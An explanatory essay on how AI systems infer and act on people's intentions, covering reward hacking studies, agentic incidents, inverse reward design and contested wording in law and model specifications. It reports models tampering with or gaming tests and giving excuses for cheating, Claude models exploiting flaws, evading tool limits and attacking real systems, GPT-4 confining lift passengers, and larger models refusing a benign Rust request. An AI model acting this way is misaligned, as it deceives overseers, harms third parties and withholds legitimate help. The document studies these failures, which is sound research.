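Some critics agreed that language models had made approximate values much easier to extract than anyone expected in 2007. Others replied that an approximation may not be good enough, because the harder a system searches for high-scoring outcomes, the more likely it is to find one where the approximation differs from the real values. A third group objected that the original argument depends on programmers writing a goal by hand. Nobody writes a language model's goal that way, so the argument can show at most that the genie *might* not care.

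Neither side claims that knowing what people want is the same as acting on it. Researchers can test whether models do act on it.

### What models say about the user's intention

The clearest tests involve reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that the task's designers didn't intend. The independent evaluator METR collected examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), mostly from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In tests of software engineering and AI research, o3 sometimes interfered with the scoring instead of doing the work. It did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, perhaps because it could see the whole scoring program there. On one task, o3 eventually did it in every run.

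METR then showed o3 one of o3's own plans for cheating and asked whether the plan fit the user's intention. o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions did fit the user's intention, so misreading that intention may explain part of the problem.

A later "no" doesn't prove that the model had the user's intention in mind when it acted. Models are often better at judging behaviour than at producing it, as Sieker and Zarrieß found with word choice. But o3's written reasoning also suggests that it had the intention in mind. METR built a program to flag suspicious reasoning, OpenAI ran it on past sessions, and the flagged passages that METR reviewed discussed how to cheat.

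METR also tried telling o3 what it wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results for one task, with 20 attempts per prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

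With so few attempts, the differences could be due to chance, but no wording came close to stopping the behaviour. The instruction to use intended methods is the most informative, because following it requires the model to infer the designer's purpose and act on it.

There are more innocent explanations. The model may have treated the task as a game in which finding a loophole counts as skill, and METR expected the Alzheimer's story to look contrived to the model. People who tried METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated this way. The participants had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

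### When the tests contradict the instructions

In METR's tasks, a reviewer had to decide what counted as cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed that judgement by altering the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might describe a function that should return 2, while a test passes only if it returns 3. In the prompt, they told the model to put the instructions first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so the ideal pass rate was 0%.

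Each of 349 tasks based on real software projects had one altered test result, and passing counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. Stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. On short, self-contained problems altered in the same way, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

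On the short problems, how often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a version where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of problems under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt included the instruction to follow the specification "and pass all tests", so a model that satisfied a faulty test was arguably doing part of what it had been asked. But both models also cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to implement the specification and not to modify the tests.

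On the larger software projects, strict wording helped much less, lowering GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end the task by flagging it for a person worked better, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Without that option, a failed submission led only to another attempt, so GPT-5 and o3 may have cheated partly because they had no approved way to stop.

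It isn't always clear whether a model misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them. In one case, Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated settings in a database program, but a faulty test required it to prefer an outdated one. The model wrote that it was keeping the old behaviour for backward compatibility, a normal concern among programmers. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. A second model, which was checking for cheating, accepted the explanation.

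### Whether stronger models do it more

All of those models are from 2025, and reward hacking has continued in their successors. According to Rogero, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on METR's main set of software tasks. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

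The relation to capability is less clear. Cursor found that stronger models generally cheated more, except among GPT models, but *SpecBench*, another 2026 benchmark, found less reward hacking in more capable models. These studies used different tasks and definitions, and some behavior that could count as cheating, such as a coding agent looking up an existing fix, may be just what an ordinary user would like. Rogero works at MIRI, which has argued for decades that capable AI may not do what people want, but the report includes the evidence against a simple trend.

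One experiment it describes comes close to testing the second premise. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program preferred, then looked at what it did when these conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training progressed. The model had information about both, so the result concerns which one it acted on. It also suggests that more training can make a model more responsive to the wrong target. Users can infer little from size alone here, because the outcome depends on what the training rewarded.

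An obvious remedy is to use one model's understanding of intent to detect cheating by another during training, and to penalise it. Barnett's point is important because of uses like this. METR warned that these penalties could teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses, and preferred fixing the loophole in the scoring.

### Actions outside the test

Reward hacking on a benchmark mostly harms the benchmark, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes behaviour that reached real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it shouldn't have, got round data restrictions, and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude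 sent a made-up tip to the police. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed earlier.

A fee or an access limit has an obvious purpose, and getting round it defeats that purpose even if nobody explicitly forbade it. But we can't tell from the actions alone whether Claude overlooked the purpose or saw it and carried on.

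In its September assessment, Anthropic examined that question by rerunning the models from four of the more serious incidents with altered evidence. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it attacked real systems. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise network. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This looks like ordinary specification risk, since the prompt left out the limits and the model guessed them wrongly. A better guess or a fuller prompt would probably have helped.

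Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Clearer evidence made it acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding task were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic called this biased reasoning.

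If that diagnosis is right, pursuing a task can distort how a model interprets its situation. Most tests of pragmatic inference would miss this, because a model explaining why Juan can't come to the party gains nothing by getting it wrong. But an agent close to finishing a task may have learned to favour whichever interpretation lets it finish.

In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so they could behave better or worse in a real case.

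In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both sets of incidents, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out an attack.

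### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Another approach is to design the system to act on what it infers. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the goal its designer wrote down as evidence about the goal the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her instructions don't penalize lava, so a robot that takes them literally drives through it.

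The method assumes that a designer tends to write down goals that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

Here w is the goal Alice intends, a list of weights for features such as dirt, grass and lava, and w̃ is the goal she writes down. M is the set of conditions she had in mind. φ̃ is how much of each feature the robot is expected to encounter if it follows w̃ in those conditions. Multiplying each amount by its intended weight and adding the results gives w·φ̃, which measures how good that behaviour is by Alice's standards. The larger β is, the better the robot assumes Alice is at writing goals.

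Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended goal:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the goal's probability before Alice wrote anything, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the goals she could have written.

Suppose two possible intentions differ only in their weight for lava, which is zero in one and a heavy penalty in the other. Alice's maps had no lava, so the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero and both intentions give the same w·φ̃. Z(w) is also the same for both, since no goal could have led the robot into lava on those maps. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's instructions, though it learns a lot about dirt and grass. If it initially assigned the two intentions equal probability, it still does.

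The robot also needs a rule for acting under this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it sample plausible goals and choose the route with the best worst-case result across them, so it went round the lava. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a literal robot did, even when it received only raw sensor readings and had no category for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into familiar types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The sorting made it harder for the other robot to infer which goals Alice might have had in mind and how uncertain to be about them.

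This is close to the Rational Speech Act model, a comparison Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also draw. The designer is the speaker, and the robot infers why she chose this goal over the alternatives. In the restaurant example, the owner was probably picturing customers who cancel in good time. Her request is good evidence of how she wants those customers treated but very weak evidence of what she wants for someone who cancels an hour before dinner, so the agent should ask before promising that person a refund.

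A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold, so the researchers expected it to be important for the robot to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also fails if none of the goals the robot considers is close to the real one. And it relies on a planner built to pursue the inferred goal. Today's language models have no separate planner of this kind, so whether they act on their inferences depends on training.

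### Reading in more than the person meant

Mistaken inferences become more dangerous once a system acts on them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two ways for a robot to learn a goal by watching someone. A literal person just pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the goal to a literal observer. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

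Suppose the robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and thinks beforehand that the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, now thinks there is a 2/3 probability that the grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching it, is certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it otherwise. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking home.

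Milli and Dragan proved that the results always fall in this order, whatever the task, as long as the person and the robot share the same payoff U:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The proof has one step for each inequality. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal one can't help. A pedagogic person has adapted to the literal robot, so they do at least as well with it as a literal person would. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic one can't help either. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one therefore never does better than a robot that makes the opposite mistake, and usually does worse.

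They then used data from 60 people who had moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half were just playing for points, and the other half knew that a learner would study their moves. The robots had to work out which colours were dangerous. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one. The proof does not predict this, though the difference could be due to chance.

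Part of the reason is that people taught less consistently than the theory assumed. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mix of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop explains only part of the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

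Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of human behaviour didn't help. Milli and Dragan constructed an example in which one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but is worse at inferring the goals behind it. Language models first learn by predicting what people write, so in principle they could also get better at prediction without improving as much at inferring what people want.

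This doesn't make literal assistants a good idea. A literal assistant would book the wheelchair user a table upstairs, and the best pairing in the proof has both sides pedagogic. A conversation is also far more complex than a grid of coloured tiles, but a model can easily make the same mistake with language, especially when it interprets what someone left out. A user who doesn't mention a budget may not have one, or may not have thought of it yet. The restaurant owner didn't mention late cancellations. An agent that assumes she chose every word to instruct it could conclude that she wants to refund everyone, since she would otherwise have mentioned an exception. Inverse reward design avoids this conclusion only if the agent correctly guesses which situations she had in mind.

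## Requests whose intended meaning is contested

The restaurant owner knew how she wanted to treat late cancellations but didn't think to mention it. Suppose she had written instead, "Add a page where customers can cancel a booking, and make the refunds fair." Even an agent that knew everything she was thinking might not know what to build, because people can dispute the meaning of this request for at least four reasons.

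The owner may have no settled intention. If she has never thought about a customer who cancels from a hospital bed, the agent cannot discover what she meant for that customer. If the agent asked, her answer would be a new decision, and it might depend on how the agent worded the question.

A request may have several authors who meant different things by it. For example, a business owner and her partner might agree on the word "fair" when she means a day's notice and he means a week's. Groups sometimes choose loose wording because it allows such differences. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that ambiguous drafting helps legislators agree on a law, since each can support it with a preferred meaning in mind.

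The person who writes a request may disagree with the people it affects about what it means. A customer who sees "fair refunds" on the website could reasonably expect their money back if their child falls ill. Even if the agent inferred exactly what the owner intended, it could not determine from that alone whether the customer has a good claim.

The word "fair" also has rival readings. It could mean treating every customer alike, making allowances for bad luck, or keeping only what the cancellation cost the restaurant. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas such as democracy and social justice "essentially contested concepts", because people keep disputing their proper use with good arguments on each side. Picking one reading may not end the argument. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give the example of "harmful", which could refer to physical,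 emotional or reputational harm. People who settle on emotional harm can still disagree about whether a particular remark caused any.

### Why competent listeners can disagree

Suppose the owner's policy is to refund anyone who gives "reasonable notice", which could mean a day or a week. Two people agree that she would use the phrase with probability 0.6 if she meant a day and 0.3 if she meant a week. But one works in a café and gives the two meanings equal prior probabilities. The other manages a banqueting hall, where the kitchen orders food well ahead, and gives "a day" a prior probability of only 0.2.

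Using Bayes' rule, the café worker calculates a probability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 0.67, that she meant a day. The banqueting manager calculates 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or 0.33. They heard the same words and neither made a mistake, but they favour opposite readings because their priors differ, as happened with "some" in the RSA calculation.

Writing the rule in terms of odds shows why better inference need not help:

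Odds after hearing the phrase = odds before × (0.6 / 0.3)

The phrase doubles both people's odds on "a day", raising the café worker's from 1 to 2 and the banqueting manager's from 0.25 to 0.5. The café worker's odds are still four times the manager's. If both learned more about how the owner talks, they might replace the doubling with a more accurate multiplier, but the fourfold difference would remain.

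Enough further evidence would lead both listeners to agree if the owner had a particular notice period in mind. If her other remarks were 100 times as likely from someone who meant a day, both would become at least 98% sure that she meant a day. But if she had no period in mind, there is no intended period for them to agree on. And if the dispute is over what counts as fair, they could agree about her intentions and still disagree about the refunds.

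A model could predict perfectly that 60% of customers take "reasonable notice" to mean a day and 40% take it to mean a week. It would then have nothing left to learn about how customers understand the phrase, but either reading it applied would conflict with what at least 40% of them take it to mean.

### How far people's readings vary

Most tests of implicature count one interpretation as correct. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, object that people's interpretations vary a great deal and that a single right answer hides this. On the yes-or-no test of Ruis and colleagues, some of the 14% of human answers marked wrong may be minority readings rather than mistakes. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models*, compared models with people on 708 handwritten items covering eight types of implicature,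 using multiple choice, probabilities and open-ended answers.

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models' interpretations with the distribution of people's interpretations. GPT-4o came close to that distribution in all three of the study's categories. The smaller models matched it less well overall, though Mistral 7B did fairly well on expressive remarks. Five models and a set of prompts written for the study can't establish much about the effect of size, but the measure is the right one for contested requests, because a model that can predict how people's interpretations divide can at least identify a request as contested.

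Even people often can't tell when others would interpret the same words differently. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider et al., 2025) cites two experiments on legal documents that point to a false consensus bias, in which readers overestimate how many others share their interpretation. The restaurant owner would probably think that "fair" was clear enough, and so would a customer who understood it differently.

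### Models as readers of disputed legal wording

Courts routinely deal with contested wording, and US judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In one case, a contractor's insurance covered claims from his "landscaping" work. A child was hurt on an in-ground trampoline he had installed, and the parties disputed whether installing it counted as landscaping. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means. He later did the same with "physically restrained", in a case about whether a robber who only points a gun at someone restrains them.

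Newsom's reason was that the models had been trained on an enormous range of ordinary writing. He does not want judges to ask a chatbot how to decide the case itself, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether training on so much text is enough. They used 138 invented insurance disputes from an earlier survey of more than 1,300 native English speakers in the US, which collected about 30 answers for each dispute. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss, wording the question in nine ways. Their results include the clearest comparison of models by size on disputed wording.

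| Model | Base: fit | Base: accuracy | Instruction-trained: fit | Instruction-trained: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.01 | 38% | 0.01 | 38% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.03 | 42% | 0.06 | 59% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.04 | 58% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.25 | 69% | 0.52 | 79% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 0.60 | 83% |
| Always "covered" | – | 61% | – | 61% |

"Fit" is the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's probabilities explain, where 1 is perfect. "Accuracy" is how often those probabilities favor the answer most people gave. Both figures overstate how well the models do, because they come from the wording that worked best for each model, and the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered".

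Fit improved with size, and much more so after instruction training. The effect of instruction training seems to depend on size here, since it did nothing for the smallest model and doubled the fit of the largest. But even GPT-4 disagreed with the majority in about one dispute in six. In one of these disagreements, an artist fills a bath with paint to dip her sculptures in, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought it covered the paint damage, while GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

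That is an ordinary mistake about a case most people agree on, and a better model could avoid it. When a dispute splits people evenly, a better fit only moves the model's probability towards 50%, which doesn't give the judge a better verdict.

The models' answers also depended on the wording of the question. Of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same answer under all nine wordings. Some wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether they disagree that someone is *not* covered. GPT-4 gave the same answer under at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. The instruction-trained Llama with 70 billion parameters did so in two, and the 8-billion-parameter version in 34. The smaller Llama's consistency is not evidence of better interpretation, because it answered "not covered" to all 138 disputes when asked the basic question.

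These models are old, and none of them reasoned before answering, so current ones would probably handle negatives better. Still, other work from the same period had similar results. Purushothama and colleagues describe a study by Jonathan Choi, who had 2,000 paraphrases generated for each of five legal questions and found that models' answers varied considerably between them. Waldon and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the insurance study, steered an 8-billion-parameter model to opposite conclusions by making small changes to neutral-looking questions. They accept that larger models may be harder to steer, but they didn't test this.

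Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's question, whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, 100 times. It answered "yes" 68 times, said 18 times that the trampoline could count but not in the traditional sense, and gave a conditional answer 14 times. Lee and Egbert took this as evidence of inconsistency. If ordinary speakers divide in roughly the same way, however, the 100 answers together fairly represent what "landscaping" means to people, though a judge who asks only once sees just one of those answers.

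### Models as readers of their own rules

Developers also give models written instructions that contain contested words. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, a model judges replies against principles such as avoiding harm, and the developer uses those judgements for training. The judging model's interpretation of "harm" therefore affects how the trained model behaves.

A conversation that He and colleagues had with GPT-4 shows how a model can act on its reading of a rule. They told the model that it was running a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4's response was to shut the doors and keep them inside for their own safety.

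He and colleagues then measured how often models interpret the same rule differently. They turned 56 of Anthropic's principles for Claude into rules and had five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judge whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them.

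One dissenter in five is a low threshold for disagreement, and some of the disagreement may have little to do with values. The conversations were sampled at random, so many must have been irrelevant to the rule being tested. Disagreement over whether a pancake recipe shows "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", for example, is about when the rule applies.

One of two remedies the researchers borrowed from law was to tell every judging model to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, most of these instructions reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few did.

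The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model judged each conversation under 12 methods of interpretation, and He and colleagues measured how far the verdicts diverged:

D = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of methods that lead to verdict y. D is 0 when all 12 methods agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. A second model reworded each rule to lower D. A rule to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty became a rule not to "promote or condone" them, and average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. For a rule about long-term risks to humanity, it fell from 0.337 to 0.016.

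Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the new torture rule allows a response that says nothing about torture, such as a pancake recipe, while the old one arguably required the response to oppose torture. For a cooking assistant, the new version is surely what the rule's authors wanted. He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that the rule matches its authors' intentions.

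Gur-Arieh and colleagues' deeper objection is that this approach treats disagreement as noise. When models disagree about what benefits humanity, they argue, it is because the rule requires a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. If every model gave the same answer, the choice would still be there, but it would be harder to notice. Both sides have a point, because the rules contain different kinds of dispute. Rewording works well when a rule is careless about when it applies. But if the dispute is about what "equality" requires, a rewording that ends it does so by adopting one side's view.

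In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such disputes by generating over 300,000 requests that each set two worthwhile values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied to the requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

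Judgments of replies from OpenAI's models suggest that the rules are partly responsible. Three of the twelve models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each checked 5,000 of these replies, including some of o3's own, against OpenAI's published specification. Claude found a problem with 48% of them, and the other two each found a problem with about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

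In one request, parents wanted a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared their children for college. o3 passed the reply because everything in it was true, while Claude failed it because it considered leaving out two well-established theories inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification rather than oversight. The requests were designed to cause conflict, so these rates don't describe everyday use. No people judged the same replies for comparison.

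Neither study of written rules tested the effect of size. Zhang and colleagues found 10,160 varied requests on which GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave sharply different answers, although OpenAI trains both to follow the same specification. This shows that changing the model can change how a request is read, but not which reading is better. In one case, a user asked for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is a routine technical term whose meaning programmers agree on. The smaller models helped, but the larger ones misread this clear request and refused.

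### Does the risk only move?

If better inference only moved specification risk from clear requests to contested ones, failures on contested requests would have to rise by as many as it prevents on clear requests. A hypothetical example shows how this differs from a change in the mix of failures, where failures on contested requests can become a larger share of the total even if their number does not rise.

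Suppose people find 80 of 100 requests clear and dispute the meaning of the other 20. Suppose also that a weaker model gets 30% of the clear requests wrong and a stronger model gets 5% wrong, while both models act against someone's reasonable reading in half of the disputed requests.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on 80 clear requests | 24 | 4 |
| Failures on 20 contested requests | 10 | 10 |
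| All failures | 34 | 14 |
| Contested share of failures | 29% | 71% |

The stronger model fails on as many contested requests as the weaker one and on 20 fewer clear ones. Its failures are mostly on contested requests, so anyone who studied only those failures might wrongly conclude that contested requests had become riskier.

It makes no difference if contested failures are more serious. If each counts as much as *k* ordinary ones, the totals are 24 + 10*k* and 4 + 10*k*, and the stronger model is still 20 ahead. For the total harm to stay the same, something else has to change when the stronger model arrives:

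- **People delegate more.** At 14 failures per 100 requests, they would have to make about 243 requests to get back to 34 failures.
- **They delegate more contested work.** If they still made 100 requests, about 64 would have to be contested instead of 20.
- **They check less.** If they used to catch 20 of the 34 failures in time and now catch none, 14 do harm in both cases.
- **Contested failures become costlier.** If every failure used to cost the same, each contested one would now have to cost three times as much.

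Smaller changes could also together increase the total harm. If people made 50% more requests and each contested failure did twice as much harm, the total would be 1.5 × (4 + 20), or 36, slightly more than before. But more requests also bring more benefits, and people make mistakes when they do the work themselves.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that people are drawn to delegate to language models because the models are cheap and always available, and their answers look final. In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule. Librarians working separately would probably disagree about such books, and some would keep them, but a district that relies on one model can end up applying a single interpretation in all its libraries.

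Checking may also work less well on contested requests. The restaurant owner can spot a refund that conflicts with her own reading of "fair", but she may not recognise one that conflicts with a customer's. None of this research measures how delegation, checking or costs change as models improve, so the claim that risk only moves is unproven, and whether it holds depends on how people use the models.

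The example also assumes that the stronger model does no better on contested requests. It might do better, since larger models came closer to the spread of people's readings and could use that to recognise a dispute. It might also do worse if greater confidence led it to ask less often, as reasoning training seems to have done with unanswerable questions.

### Ways of responding to a contested request

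An assistant can ask what the user means, but the usual way of calculating a question's value assumes that the user knows the answer. That assumption holds if the owner knows what she means by "fair" and has not said. If she has no view yet, the question is still useful, but the options it offers may steer her. If she and her partner meant different things, asking only her settles the matter in her favor, and asking both may end their agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the slogan "we are the 99%" united people with separate grievances about debt, housing and wages because nobody had to spell out what it meant. The assistant cannot ask the customers, because they are not in the conversation.

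Stating the chosen reading takes less of the user's time. The agent could write, "I've taken 'fair' to mean a full refund for anyone who gives a day's notice." This at least shows that there was a choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant and gets a name, with no sign that the word could have meant productivity, leadership or working well with a team. However, a busy user may approve the stated reading without thinking of any other. The customers also won't see it unless the owner publishes it.

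Offering alternatives deals with the first of those problems. Waldon and colleagues recommend that judges use models this way, to find arguments about a text that they had overlooked, and make the decision themselves. This avoids the objection in *Generative Misinterpretation* (Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein, 2026) that models are not yet fit to settle questions of interpretation in court. But someone has to choose which alternatives to list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models described "democracy" and "free speech" in only a few generic ways and left out rarer but reasonable views. A list can also make a settled question look open. For example, an insurer could benefit if a model listed two readings of a policy that nearly everyone understands in the customer's favour. And a coding agent that lists three possible refund policies can't build them all at once, so someone still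 has to choose one.

The remaining option is a rule about who decides, and it is the only one that can end a dispute between people who will never agree about what is fair. Legal systems have many such rules. Higher courts can overrule lower ones, earlier decisions bind later ones, and agencies turn vague laws into detailed regulations. An assistant could follow simpler rules, for example that the owner sets the refund policy within the limits of consumer law.

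A rule of this kind can make decisions predictable without making them acceptable to the people who lose. It also gives power to whoever writes it. The judging models in He and colleagues' study mostly read rules broadly unless told otherwise, so a developer who told them to read narrowly would change the outcome of many cases without changing the rules' wording. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object to treating models as authorities on meaning because private interests shape the models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention an extreme case in which reporters found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a divisive political question. Courts publish their reasons and the losing side can often appeal, but a customer who is refused a refund by an agent may not even learn that a model chose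 how to read the rule.

Some judges limit this problem by deciding only the case in front of them and leaving the wider question open. The restaurant's agent could similarly refund everyone who cancels a week ahead, which satisfies both the owner and her partner, and send later cancellations to the two of them with the customer's explanation attached. They would have more work, and they might still refuse to refund the parent of the sick child, but the parent could argue the case with a person.
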